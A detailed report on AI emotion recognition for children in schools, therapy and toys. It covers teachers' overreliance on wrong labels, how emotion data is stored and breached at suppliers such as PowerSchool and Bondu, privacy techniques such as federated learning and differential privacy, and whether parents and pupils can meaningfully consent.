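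Two experiments did use judgements of emotion, though adults were judging adults or artificial faces. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed participants 12 faces for half a second and asked whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. Participants then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They did so 33% of the time when the AI disagreed, but 11% of the time when another person disagreed. When the researchers presented other people's answers as an AI's, the figure was 32%, so the "AI" label itself seems to explain much of the difference.

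The researchers trained the AI in this experiment on the answers of earlier participants, who called 53% of the groups "more sad" when the true share was 50%. The AI amplified this bias and called 65% "more sad". New participants then worked with the AI for 300 rounds. They called about 50% of the groups "more sad" before working with it and 61% in the last block, even though in every round they answered before seeing the AI's response.

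In the same way, a teacher who works for months with software that mistakes resting faces for sad ones could start to see them as sad. The effect may be weaker for real teachers, because they see children for much longer than half a second and know more about them. Working with accurate software can also improve people's own estimates, as it did in a separate task with moving dots. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had equal influence.

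An emotion label may also change how people interpret what someone says. Futami, Yanase and colleagues (2022), in *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, showed Japanese students short videos with emotion scores that the researchers had skewed. In one test, 36 students watched a cheerful runner talk about a race. Those who saw lukewarm scores rated him less positively than before, and their ratings of his words and actions tended to move in the same direction as their ratings of his emotions. The effects were mostly small, and the analysis seems to count each student's six answers as independent, which would overstate the evidence. Still, a similar effect in school could lead a teacher who sees "angry" on a screen to hear a neutral remark as rude.

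### Losing the habit of looking

Teachers get better at noticing that a child is upset by asking, for example, a quiet pupil they suspect is unhappy, and finding out whether they were right. If an alert prompts the question, the teacher doesn't practise noticing the signs. If the system labels the pupil calm and the teacher therefore doesn't ask, the teacher also can't learn from the pupil's answer. New teachers have the most to lose because they have the least experience.

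No studies seem to have tested whether teachers or therapists become worse at reading children after using emotion inference. The evidence for a loss of skill comes from other tasks. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* cites a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better while they had it, but 17% worse in exams without it than students who had never used it. Those students were still learning, so the result is more relevant to trainee teachers than to experienced ones. *Addicted to AI?* surveyed trainee teachers about their use of generative AI, and a third admitted that they skipped checking its output.

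*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* also cites an argument from Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that the need for skilled human judgement grows as a system takes over more of a task. The teacher must step in when the camera cannot see a face or the software gives an implausible label. Those are often the hardest cases, and a teacher who has relied on the display will have had less practice with the easier ones.

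Displays also take attention away from children. A teacher who looks at a dashboard for 10 seconds every minute spends seven and a half minutes of a 45-minute lesson on it. This may be worthwhile if it helps the teacher notice a struggling pupil at the back. But the dashboard also directs attention to what a camera can measure, and a teacher who watches it may miss that a pupil has started sitting alone. In therapy, a signal near the child is less disruptive than a chart on a laptop, which is one advantage of the robot that showed its estimate through the lights in its eyes.

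A parent who gets a daily mood score may ask "Why were you sad at eleven o'clock?" instead of "How was school?" The child then has to explain the score before talking about the day, even if they were concentrating at eleven rather than sad. Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of how parents use these scores.

### Children who learn about their feelings from an app

Children can come to rely on the output too. *当童心遇上AI* (2026), an article from the city news outlet 深圳新闻网, describes a workshop for 20 families in Shenzhen's Jihua subdistrict on 12 August 2026. Social workers explained how AI recognises emotions. The children then used an app to photograph their own faces and enter their mood, and the app produced a personal report on their emotions. According to the article, the children discovered that AI could understand their expressions and "saw" their own emotional state clearly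 for the first time.

The children had already told the app how they felt, so an accurate report would not show that the app had read their faces, because it might have repeated what they entered. The article does not cover what happened when a child's face and stated mood disagreed, or whether anyone checked the reports. A child could leave believing that software can detect feelings from a photograph.

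In the parts of the workshop that didn't depend on the software, the children modelled their feelings in clay and the social workers taught parents to listen patiently. The app may have helped some families to start talking, but modelling in clay can do that without giving the impression that there is a correct answer. The local women's federation, which organises these events, planned three more AI workshops for parents and children.

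Adults differ in how they respond to software that describes their feelings. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), some people who saw an emotion analysis of their own messages disputed it, and one said they had not thought they were being negative. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), 12 people tried a meter meant to show the mood of their writing. Many made excuses for it when it did not match their mood, and some seemed to believe that it detected real feelings that their words did not show. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small study of smartwatches, found that people sometimes worried when the readings were worse than they felt. When the readings were better than they felt, a few people thought the watch had dismissed their negative emotions.

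Children may find it harder to disagree with the output, especially if they struggle to name their feelings. *Decoding Social Cues*, a review of AI and emotional skills in school-aged children, cites a study in which immediate feedback from a social robot increased children's trust in it and their willingness to follow its recommendations. That trust is useful when the feedback is right. In their review of emotion technology in care settings, Liu and colleagues warn that people may lose the ability to define what their own feelings mean once a system measures and classifies them. A child who says "I'm not sad" when an app labels them sad may learn to trust the app over their own experience.

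### Whether human review catches the errors

Suppliers often answer these concerns by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Whether this helps depends on how well that person can tell right output from wrong. The hypothetical school in the previous section had 24 true alerts and 97 false ones after one lesson. The table shows what remains after three invented reviewers have checked them.

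| Reviewer | True alerts kept | False alerts kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every alert | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| Rejects half of the alerts at random | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| Rejects 80% of false alerts and 10% of true ones | 22 | 19 | 53% |

The reviewer who rejects half of the alerts at random may look independent, but the remaining alerts are no more likely to be correct, and 12 distressed pupils lose their chance of help. A school therefore can't judge its review process by how often staff overrule the software. None of the three reviewers finds the six distressed pupils whom the software missed.

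A reviewer should observe the child before seeing the output, which reduces the influence of a wrong label but doesn't remove it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays on their own and then saw the AI's assessment. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points.

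With these figures, the AI would improve overall accuracy if it was right in more than about 26% of cases (4.8 / (13.4 + 4.8)). For students, who gained 13.0 points from correct output, the break-even point is about 42%. Only 20% of the school's alerts are right, which is below both thresholds. This is only a rough guide, because teachers judging feelings may respond differently from people reading X-rays.

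The reviewer also needs time to talk to the child and the authority to overrule the software without justifying the decision to a manager. In the Greek experiment, teachers who saw the AI as more responsible for its decisions tended to change harsh marks less. Goulas and colleagues measured these views after the teachers had marked the work, so the teachers may have formed them to justify their marking, rather than being influenced by them. Even so, the result supports naming a staff member responsible for each decision.

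Feedback on errors helps people judge a system, but they don't always act on that judgment. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who got feedback rated a bad assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still followed its advice in 61% of the final rounds. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study in which clinicians who had been warned that a system was unreliable still followed its wrong advice on chest X-rays.

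Human review can still catch the software's errors. In the autism study, qualified clinicians made the right decision in four of the six cases where the software was wrong, though six is a very small number. A school or clinic could check whether review works for its own staff with a method that *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends for doctors. Staff would record their own judgement, the software's output and their final decision, then count how often they changed a right judgement to a wrong one after seeing the output, and how often they did the reverse.

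Staff also need to compare their decisions about a child's emotions with the child's own account, because agreement between staff and software does not show that either is right. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, participants agreed with the AI more as their own judgement got worse, and a school could easily mistake a similar trend for evidence that the system was improving.

### What the display should show

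A display could show what the camera recorded, such as "lowered brows for 40 seconds", instead of "sad, 72%". A teacher can check this and may know that the child frowns while reading. But showing evidence can make a wrong conclusion more convincing. The trainees in the autism study could see the sentences the software underlined, and they still got all four cases wrong when its suggestion was wrong. The red sentences in the marking experiment were ordinary phrases that the report drew attention to.

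Combining several signals can also lead to overreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system. Besides the overall advice, some saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the advice more, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments conflicted, showing them made no difference. A teacher who sees "face: sad" and "voice: sad" may also treat the match as proof. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for reliability.

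A system can also abstain from giving a label, as the classifier that Wang and colleagues built sometimes does. This prevents some commission errors because the teacher has no label to act on. But it can cause omission errors if the display leaves the child's entry blank and the teacher assumes nothing is wrong. A message such as "no reliable reading this lesson" would be clearer.

The display could instead prompt the adult to ask a question, such as "How are you finding this exercise?", without naming an emotion. This leaves the answer to the child and keeps the teacher in the habit of asking. It resembles cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. According to research that Mishra and colleagues cite, cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but takes more effort. Such prompts would be impractical with 121 alerts a lesson.

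The software could also put the question to the pupil privately before any adult sees a label, much as the Alongside chatbot does with signs of risk. In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 132 Australian university students videos of imagined classroom systems. The students disliked having their faces or gaze monitored, and they preferred hints from the system to a teacher stepping in, partly because they feared embarrassment in front of others. The researchers recommend giving the student private feedback before involving a teacher. Younger children may want an adult's help sooner, and a pupil in serious distress may dismiss the question, so a private prompt should not be the only way to reach them.

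No experiment seems to have compared these designs for emotion labels on children. Researchers could show teachers recordings of children who later described how they felt, and randomly assign each teacher to see a label, a description, or a prompt to ask the child. They could then count how often teachers accepted a wrong label and how often they overlooked an upset child.

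## What data is collected, kept and exposed

An emotion recognition system can store the label it shows a teacher for years, along with data from every step between the camera and the screen. People who never met the child, such as the supplier's staff, a later school or someone who steals the data, may then be able to read these records.

### From the camera to the archive

The table shows a plausible setup for a camera system that a school buys for its classrooms. It doesn't describe a particular product, because suppliers set these systems up differently. A small computer in each room finds and labels the faces, and the supplier's servers run the dashboard that teachers use.

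| Data | Who holds it | How long it may last | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the lesson | The school | Days or weeks, unless someone saves a clip | Everything in view, such as who cried or arrived late |
| Face crops | The classroom computer, and the supplier if it collects examples of errors | Seconds, or years in a training collection | Identity, skin colour, injuries, religious dress |
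| Numerical features | The classroom computer or the supplier | Seconds, or until the supplier no longer needs them for testing | Identity, if someone has another picture to compare |
| Emotion labels and percentages | The supplier | Until someone deletes the pupil's record | What the software estimated about a named child at a given second |
| Time-stamped histories and reports | The supplier, school files, parents' phones | The child's whole time at school, or longer | Patterns over months |
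| Supplier's logs | The supplier and its hosting company | Months or years | When a device was in use, roughly where, and who opened a record |
| Model updates | The supplier's training server | Briefly, though their effect on the model remains | Possibly the label and features of the pictures behind them |

Storage costs encourage schools to delete the video and keep the emotion labels. At 4 megabits per second, video of a 45-minute lesson takes up 1.35 gigabytes, and a term of 360 lessons takes up 486 gigabytes. If the software saves a one-byte label every second for each of 40 pupils, it produces 972,000 labels per pupil over the term, which take up about 39 megabytes for the whole class.

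Therapy records can be more revealing because they often begin with a diagnosis. Wan and colleagues designed an app for autistic children in which staff first record the child's age, gender and medical history and score the child on an autism rating scale. A cloud system then combines the ratings with the child's training record. The system's administrators, who have no part in the child's treatment, can also see the results.

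### Why a wrong label is still sensitive

Someone reading an old label usually can't tell whether it was right. If the software labelled a pupil "distressed" thirty times, the file is the same whether the pupil was distressed or squinting at the board. EU laws define biometric data in two different ways, but under either definition the file can affect how adults treat the pupil.

School records already contain guesses that look like facts. According to Privacy International's *From Playground to Database*, some schools in England had permission to guess a pupil's ethnicity when a parent had not stated it. A parent can correct a wrong ethnicity much more easily than a wrong record of how their child felt in the past.

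Wrong labels can also reveal true information about a child. If the software labels a pupil angry in most lessons because a facial palsy pulls down one side of the mouth, the label history points to a medical condition. If a pupil's labels change abruptly one week, a reader may guess that the pupil has been bereaved or started a new medicine. The time stamps are accurate even when the labels are wrong, so the history also shows when the child was absent.

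### Why deleting the video does not delete the inference

The software computes an emotion label from the video and stores it in a separate record, so deleting the video does not delete the label.

Bondu sells a talking toy that uses large language models to converse with children. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) reports that the company automatically deleted audio recordings after a set period but kept transcripts of every conversation. The transcripts were much easier to search than audio. Emotion labels are even easier to search, since anyone with access can sort a school's pupils by how often the software labeled them sad.

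If a school deletes the video but keeps the emotion labels, it also deletes the evidence of mistakes. A parent who disputes an "angry" label from March can't show that the child was frowning at a difficult sum. Keeping the video for longer would solve this but create a bigger privacy risk. The school could avoid both problems by deleting the labels on the same day as the video, including any copies in reports and backups, but it would then have no record of changes in a child's state.

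### Secondary use

Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the original one. For emotion inference, the most likely secondary use is improving the product. Refitting a model to children's faces requires labelled pictures of children, so suppliers have a good reason to keep such pictures. Wan and colleagues list as an advantage of their app that children's repeated use helps to develop it further. Miko, which sells a talking robot for children, states in its *Privacy policy* that it may use recordings of children's voices to improve its voice recognition, although it trains the part that adapts to accents on the robot itself.

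Companies may also keep data longer than they need it for its original purpose. US Senator Blackburn's office wrote to Miko, which makes a robot for children, quoting a policy that allows the company to collect data on users' "emotional states" and to keep biometric data for up to three years after the last use. The office asked what the emotional data consists of and why the company needs the biometric data for so long.

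Profiling combines emotion labels with other records. Privacy International reports that school information systems in England combine pupils' home addresses, ethnicity, health and safeguarding records, often in a company's cloud. Schools may add information from the police or social care, and some use products that turn pupils' behaviour into scores and predictions. The national database has kept named pupil records indefinitely since 2002. Privacy International does not list emotion labels among these data, but a school that bought an emotion recognition system could easily add them.

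Storing emotion labels also lets schools use them in later disciplinary investigations, whereas a live display only lets a teacher respond in the moment. A head teacher investigating a fight could search the previous month's records for pupils often labelled "angry", and would probably find children whom the software regularly misreads.

Advertising is a more speculative risk. A company that knew when a child was bored or lonely could choose that moment to promote a purchase or another game. Senator Blumenthal's office has warned that AI toys may let companies make money from children's data. None of the incidents described below involved an advertiser using emotion labels.

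### Siblings, classmates and staff

Cameras and microphones collect data on everyone in range, whether or not anyone asked their permission. If parents refuse to let their child take part, the software still has to find that child's face, and probably identify it, before ignoring it. The school could instead seat the child out of the camera's view, but that would single the child out and might put them at the back of the room.

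A classroom system also produces data about the teacher. A school could treat a class's average engagement score as a rating of the lesson and use it to compare staff, even though the score may reflect the time of day or the position of the camera. In therapy, the system may analyze a relative of the child, as Superpower Glass does.

If a sibling leans into the picture while a pupil works on a laptop at home, the sibling's expression may end up in the pupil's record. Toys mostly capture bystanders through sound. The *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) from Fairplay, an American campaign group, warns that these toys may pick up private family conversations or record visiting children whose parents have not agreed. Miko acknowledges in its policy that its robot may capture the voices of people nearby.

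Children who talk to another family's toy are particularly vulnerable, because their parents may not know that a recording exists. In a letter to Bondu, US Senator Hassan (2026) asked whether the company protects these children's data.

### Breaches at school suppliers

There seem to be no public reports of emotion labels being stolen from a classroom system, so the best guide to the risk is what has happened to other data that companies hold on children.

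The largest case involved PowerSchool, an American company whose software stores student records. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025), which does not name the company, Matthew Lane used stolen login details to enter its network between August and December 2024 and copied the records to a server he had rented in Ukraine. The company then received a demand for about $2.85 million in Bitcoin, with a threat to release names, home addresses, Social Security numbers, medical information and other data. In October 2025, a court sentenced Lane, then 20, to four years in prison.

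The Record's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers* reports that the breach affected 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers. About 6,500 of PowerSchool's 18,000 customers had data exposed. If thousands of schools stored children's emotion histories with one supplier, a single stolen password could expose those histories in the same way.

PowerSchool said it had paid a ransom to prevent the release of the data. CP24 (2025), a Toronto news channel, reports that several Canadian school boards received a new demand the following May. A victim who pays can't check whether the thief has destroyed every copy.

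Old records made the breach much larger. Ontario's privacy commissioner, quoted by Global News, said school boards had collected sensitive information they didn't need for education. Some boards had also kept records for decades. The Peel District School Board's data went back to 1965, so the theft could have affected people close to retirement.

The student records involved in the PowerSchool breach in Newfoundland and Labrador went back to 1995 and included the health insurance numbers of 244,917 current and former students. The province's privacy commissioner concluded in *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026) that the education department had no authority to collect or keep those numbers. The commissioner attributed the breach mainly to PowerSchool's failure to do what it had promised, and found that the department had no adequate means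 of checking that it had. A school that relies on a contract clause with an emotion inference supplier would be in the same position.

Such breaches continued in 2026. In August, attackers breached Frontline Education, which supplies software to American school districts. Kovacs (2026), in *Over 3 Million People Hit by Frontline Education Data Breach*, reports that the breach affected more than three million staff and students, after earlier state filings had suggested 1.3 million. In October, Blume, Khouri and Kaleem (2026), in *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach*, reported a breach involving the testing company ETS, in which hackers stole data on millions of current and former pupils who had taken California's mandatory tests. Like a mandatory test, a classroom camera would be hard for pupils to avoid.

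### Exposures at toy makers

Data from toys is closer to emotion data, because children tell toys what they like, fear and want. In January 2026, Thacker and a fellow security researcher, Joel Margolis, found a Bondu web page with a Google login button. When they logged in with an ordinary Google account, the page opened the company's administration panel.

The panel let them see every child's name, birth date and conversation transcripts, the names of family members, and the goals parents had set for the child. They could also see each toy's approximate location and could have installed new software on it. Hassan reports that there were more than 50,000 transcripts and that the toy's users are three to nine years old.

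Bondu took the panel offline within ten minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaws by the next day. According to Thacker, its logs showed no access by other outsiders, so no data is known to have been stolen, unlike in the PowerSchool breach. But all Bondu staff had been able to read what children told their toys, because the whole company shared customer support work. Thacker also found signs that the toy's software sent the child's profile and earlier conversations to outside language models as context for its replies.

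OECD's *AI Toy Maker Exposes Children's Conversations in Data Breach* (2026) describes a public, unsecured database with thousands of the Miko robot's spoken replies to children, some of which revealed personal details. Staff of two US senators had tested a Miko 3 robot by recording its network traffic. A reply such as "I'm sorry your parents are fighting" would reveal a good deal about a child, even if the database held none of the child's own words.

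### Processing on the device

Technical protections reduce how much of this data leaves the room. The simplest is to analyse the images on the camera, tablet or classroom computer and send out only the results. The supplier then has no footage for hackers to steal or its staff to watch.

On-device processing protects only the data that stays on the device. A Miko executive told NPR that the robot processes all visual data locally and never sends it to the cloud, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). That may be true of the camera, but it did not protect the spoken replies in the public database. A school told that data is "processed on the device" would still need to ask whether that includes the labels, logs and sound.

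### Blurring faces and keeping only features

Blurring makes a face harder to recognise in stored video. But if the software reads faces before blurring them, it has already labelled the emotions. If it reads them afterwards, the blur has to leave expressions visible enough for the software to infer emotions. Classmates and teachers could often still recognise a blurred pupil from the seat, clothes and hair.

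Software can identify a child from stored numerical features even after the pictures are deleted, although a list of several hundred numbers means nothing to a person. The software computes the features of a known photograph, such as one from the school's website, and looks for the closest stored list.

*Automated Visual Attention Detection using Mobile Eye Tracking in Behavioral Classroom Studies* shows that pupils can be identified in classroom video from few labelled pictures. The researchers filmed four classes of 14 to 25 pupils from a camera on the teacher's glasses and labelled the pupils in only the first minute. Simple classifiers then used face features to identify which pupil the teacher was looking at in the rest of the video. Accuracy was about 90% in a small classroom and 70% in one with U-shaped seating, compared with 4% to 7% for random guessing.

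Those features came from networks trained to tell people apart. Features meant for recognizing emotion or engagement may identify people less well, but they can still contain identifying information. In the earlier test of CLIP, webcam pictures grouped by student rather than by engagement. An attacker who can run the same network on many faces can also train a second network to reconstruct an approximate face from the features.

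### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one child from a published result. The software adds random noise to the result, so that it would look nearly the same with or without that child's data. For every possible result, the rule requires that

P(result with the child's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

and the same with the two sides swapped. The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more noise.

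A school might publish how many pupils in a class of 40 the software labelled "sad" during a lesson. One child can change the count by at most 1, so a standard privacy method adds random noise that typically shifts it by 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5, the published count is off by three or more in about 22% of lessons. If a classmate thought there was a 10% chance that a certain pupil had the label, seeing the published count could raise that estimate to at most 15.5%.

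An error of three matters a great deal in a count for a class of 40 but very little in one for a whole city, so the method suits statistics about large groups, not alerts about individual children. To protect one pupil's yes-or-no alert equally well, the software would have to report the wrong answer 38% of the time.

The protection also weakens with each count the school publishes. If it publishes one after each of 360 lessons, simply adding up the privacy losses gives a total ε of 180, which is too high to guarantee any useful privacy. Better methods of adding them up give a lower total, but it still rises with every lesson.

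### Federated learning and the Moodle trial

Federated learning protects the pictures used to train a model. Each device trains its own copy on local data and sends a central server only the changes to the model's weights. The server averages the changes from *N* devices,

Δ*w* = (Δ*w*₁ + Δ*w*₂ + … + Δ*w*ₙ) / *N*,

and sends the improved model back. The devices share what they learned from the pictures without sharing the pictures.

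The 2025 trial in the learning platform Moodle is the most detailed example in education, but its participants were not children. Luján-Mora reports that they were 150 university students in Ecuador, aged 18 to 25 and studying computing, electronics or networks. The students' own phones, tablets and laptops analysed their faces, voices and written answers. The students gave explicit consent and could withdraw it at any time.

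The system's precision was 87%, compared with 90% for a system that processes the data centrally, so protecting the students' privacy lowered precision by only three percentage points. Precision was 90% for happiness but only 78% for anxiety, which a counsellor would care about more. The average over the six emotions listed is about 84%, so the 87% figure may give more weight to the more common emotions.

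Participation rose 15%, from 67.5% in a semester before the system arrived to 77.6% in a semester after. The study had no comparison group and no test of statistical significance, and Luján-Mora acknowledges that the figures don't establish a cause. Different courses or teachers could have produced the gain. The system also sent students encouraging messages and recommendations, which might have increased their activity even if the emotion labels had been random.

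The trial's privacy claims also need qualification. Only model updates were supposed to leave the devices, and teachers were supposed to see only class-wide patterns. Yet the sample teacher screen shows a single student's forum post with the label "anxiety" and a confidence score. The researchers also plotted each student's grades against that student's most common emotion, so someone must have linked the two sets of records. The study's data statement describes a dataset of sensitive emotional information that other researchers may apply to use.

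The university's Moodle server stores students' forum posts and exam answers, so their written work was never purely local. The 42 students and six instructors surveyed rated their confidence in the system's privacy at 4.4 out of 5. This rating measures how safe they felt, which may have depended on the claim that no emotional data left their devices.

### What model updates can still leak

In the simplest case, a model update reveals both the emotion label and the features of the picture behind it. Suppose a device trains the classifier head only on the earlier picture of the child whose scores gave 55% surprise, 37% fear and 8% happy. The picture is labelled "fear" and has just two features, 2 and −1. For each emotion, the standard training method computes an error, which is the predicted share minus 1 for the correct label and the predicted share itself for the others. It changes the emotion's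 constant in proportion to the error, and each of its weights in proportion to the error times the matching feature.

| | Surprise | Fear | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Correct label | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Error (sets the change to the constant) | 0.55 | −0.63 | 0.08 |
| Error × first feature | 1.10 | −1.26 | 0.16 |
| Error × second feature | −0.55 | 0.63 | −0.08 |

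The server receives the last three rows, multiplied by a fixed number. Only the error for fear has the opposite sign from the others, so the label must have been "fear". Dividing −1.26 and 0.63 by −0.63 cancels the fixed number and gives 2 and −1, the exact features of the child's face.

Real updates are harder to read because each device trains on many pictures over several rounds (three to five in the Moodle trial). The changes blend together, so an attacker has to search for pictures that would have produced a similar blend. But an update that pushes the model strongly towards "sad" still suggests that the user's recent pictures mostly had that label. The finished model can also leak information, because unusually high confidence about a photograph may mean that it was in the training data.

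The Moodle system encrypted the updates on their way to the server. Encryption stops eavesdroppers, but the server has to decrypt the updates to average them, so the operator could still inspect each one. Secure aggregation addresses this by having each pair of devices agree on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The numbers cancel in the total, so the server learns the average without seeing any single update.

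Differential privacy can limit what the averaged updates reveal about any one child. Each device caps the size of its update and adds noise. The cap and the noise also make it harder for the model to learn from children whose expressions are uncommon, such as some autistic children.

Withdrawing consent is difficult too. Luján-Mora reports that the system deletes a student's data on request, but this does not remove the student's influence from a model that has already averaged it in. Removing that influence may require retraining the model without that student's data.

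### The reading that remains

All these methods protect the recording, or what somebody could reconstruct from it, but the system still infers the child's feelings. A classroom camera that never sends out a picture, keeps no features and trains its model without leaking anything can still show the teacher the label "angry" for a named pupil. That label can be just as wrong, lead to the same reprimand and stay in the same file.

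Reducing that risk means producing fewer readings or showing them to fewer people. A system could report only on the whole class and discard each pupil's label within a second, as long as the class is large enough to hide individual pupils. Or it could show each estimate only to the pupil and delete it at the end of the lesson. Neither design would leave a history of each pupil's readings for a head teacher to search or a hacker to steal, but they also wouldn't alert a counsellor to a pupil in danger. A school that bought the system to find distressed children would therefore have to keep at least some of the data that puts them at risk.

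## Who can consent, and to what

Outsiders have less reason to object to emotion recognition if a family understands what the software does and freely agrees to it. With a child, that agreement involves two people, because a parent can usually sign the form but the software estimates the child's feelings.

### The conditions of valid consent

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, sets out the conditions for valid consent in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Even valid consent doesn't justify collecting more data than the stated purpose requires.

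For consent to be informed, people need to know at least who is collecting the data, what kind of data it is, what it is for and that they can withdraw. A school could explain all of this without mentioning the error rate. In the hypothetical school where 30 of 1,000 pupils were in distress, four in five alerts were false, and parents who didn't know that could hardly judge what they were agreeing to. Few schools could give parents such a figure for their own pupils. A therapist can at least show a parent the screen and point out the software's recent mistakes.

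Consent is specific if people can accept one purpose and refuse another. A purpose such as "supporting wellbeing" could cover a live display for the teacher, a permanent file, a report to parents and a disciplinary investigation, so a school would need to ask about each one separately. A therapist could ask for consent to let a robot pick the next game, and separately for consent to send recordings to the supplier.

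The European Data Protection Board treats consent as free only if people can refuse without being penalised. In its example, a state school asks to print students' photographs in its magazine, and students have a real choice if those who refuse lose nothing. Pupils can't refuse emotion recognition in lessons as freely, because they have to attend and the teacher who sees the software's emotion labels also gives the marks. A family in therapy can more easily decline the software and keep the therapist, unless the clinic gives faster appointments to families who accept.

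A therapist can also switch off a device during a session, whereas a classroom camera keeps filming the whole room. A pupil on a learning platform could turn off the laptop camera, but only if the rest of the program kept working. In another of the Board's examples, an app works less well after a user withdraws consent to unnecessary data collection, and the Board concludes that the consent was never valid.

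### The Swedish attendance case

The clearest test of whether consent at school is freely given involved facial recognition. *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), a decision by Sweden's data protection authority, Datainspektionen, describes a three-week trial with 22 students at an upper secondary school in Skellefteå. A camera filmed them as they entered the classroom, and software compared their faces with stored pictures to take the register. The school board said that taking the register by hand used 10 minutes of each lesson and that the system would save 17,280 hours a year.

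As precautions, the board kept the computer offline in a locked cabinet, obtained guardians' explicit approval, and let students withdraw at any time. Teachers would record attendance in the usual way for students who did not take part.

Datainspektionen still fined the board 200,000 kronor, partly because the consent was not free. Students depend on the school for their grades, student finance and education, and so for later work or study. Consent might be valid for a school photograph, but attendance is a check that the school imposes on students. The authority added that the law makes no exception for trials. MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021) reports that a Stockholm appeal court rejected the board's appeal in 2021 and agreed about consent. Digital Freedom Fund's *Protecting Children's Digital Rights in Schools* reports that French regulators reached a similar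 result over facial recognition gates at two high schools in Marseille and Nice, where students had also consented.

Most of this reasoning also applies to emotion inference, because pupils depend on the school whichever software the camera uses. Emotion inference is worse for pupils in one respect, because a wrong "angry" label is harder to disprove than a wrong absence mark.

Emotion recognition seems closer to the attendance case than to the magazine photograph whenever the labels reach staff who mark, discipline or refer pupils. Staff who are looking for distressed pupils may wonder what a pupil who refuses has to hide. A school could reply that it has to take attendance but doesn't have to record feelings, so a pupil who refuses misses nothing. This would be a good reply if refusing had no consequences.

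### One refusal in a filmed class

Suppose that each family in a class of 30 agrees to the camera with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21, or 21%.

So nearly four in five classes would include at least one refusal, even though few families object. This estimate treats each answer as independent, but real answers are not. *Challenges for consent and community engagement*, which describes a health trial in Kenyan schools, reports that when one older pupil refused the health assessment, others sometimes followed.

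The Board suggests that an employer filming in an office can offer an equivalent desk elsewhere to people who don't want to appear. A school can't easily offer a pupil an equivalent seat out of the camera's view. It could leave the camera off for the whole class if any family refuses, but then one family decides for 30 pupils, and its child may face resentment if the others find out. The school could reduce that pressure by collecting the answers privately and announcing only that the camera will stay off. Many classes would then have no camera, which follows from giving families a real right to refuse software that films everybody.

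### What parents say

McStay and Rosner surveyed 1,000 UK parents online in February 2020, asking about toys and about a wearable device that would report a child's emotional state to the parent. The table gives percentages and omits "don't know" answers.

| | Comfortable or agree | Neither | Uncomfortable or disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with connected toys that process data about a child's emotions | 30 | 20 | 48 |
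| Comfort with giving their child the wearable | 43 | 18 | 37 |
| The wearable would help with parenting | 43 | 27 | 29 |
| It is intrusive | 59 | 26 | 14 |
| I wouldn't know what to do with the information | 42 | 30 | 26 |
| I would worry about who has access to the data | 80 | 11 | 8 |
| Makers of such toys must report suspected abuse, self-harm or severe distress | 54 | 21 | 17 |

Of the parents, 43% were comfortable with the wearable and 80% worried about who would see the data. At least 23% therefore felt both, so a parent who consents may still have serious reservations. McStay and Rosner see an apparent paradox in parents expecting help from the device but not knowing what to do with its output. However, these could be entirely different parents, since the two groups make up only 43% and 42% of the total.

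The survey did not explain the technology or its doubtful accuracy, a limitation noted in the paper, so parents may have assumed that it works. The survey also covered products that parents buy themselves, and they might answer differently about cameras in a school.

When parents ranked seven ways of being told about a toy's data collection, the most common first choice was a notice on the box (30%). Josh Golin, an American campaigner, told McStay and Rosner that consent isn't really informed once the toy is at home and the child is excited about it. A school creates a similar problem if it sends out the consent form after installing the cameras.

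### How the capacity to agree grows

Assent is a child's own agreement, sought in addition to the parent's consent. Most of what researchers know about it comes from medical studies. Norberg Wieslander, Godskesen and colleagues (2026), in *Why children's research assent matters*, report that children aged five to seven can understand key ideas about a study and state a preference. They also report that the World Health Organization recommends seeking assent from about age seven. *Children's Understanding of Informed Assents in Research Studies* cites work that found children generally competent to decide about research from age 11.2. Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015), in *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, argue for full consent from age twelve.

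These ages may be too low for emotion inference. Children who agree to a blood test know roughly what a needle does, but to agree to an emotion camera they have to understand that software is guessing, that it may be wrong and that somebody may read the guess years later. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues recommend asking children to explain the study back in their own words. A child who answers "the camera knows when I'm sad" has misunderstood, and somebody should correct this before accepting the child's agreement.

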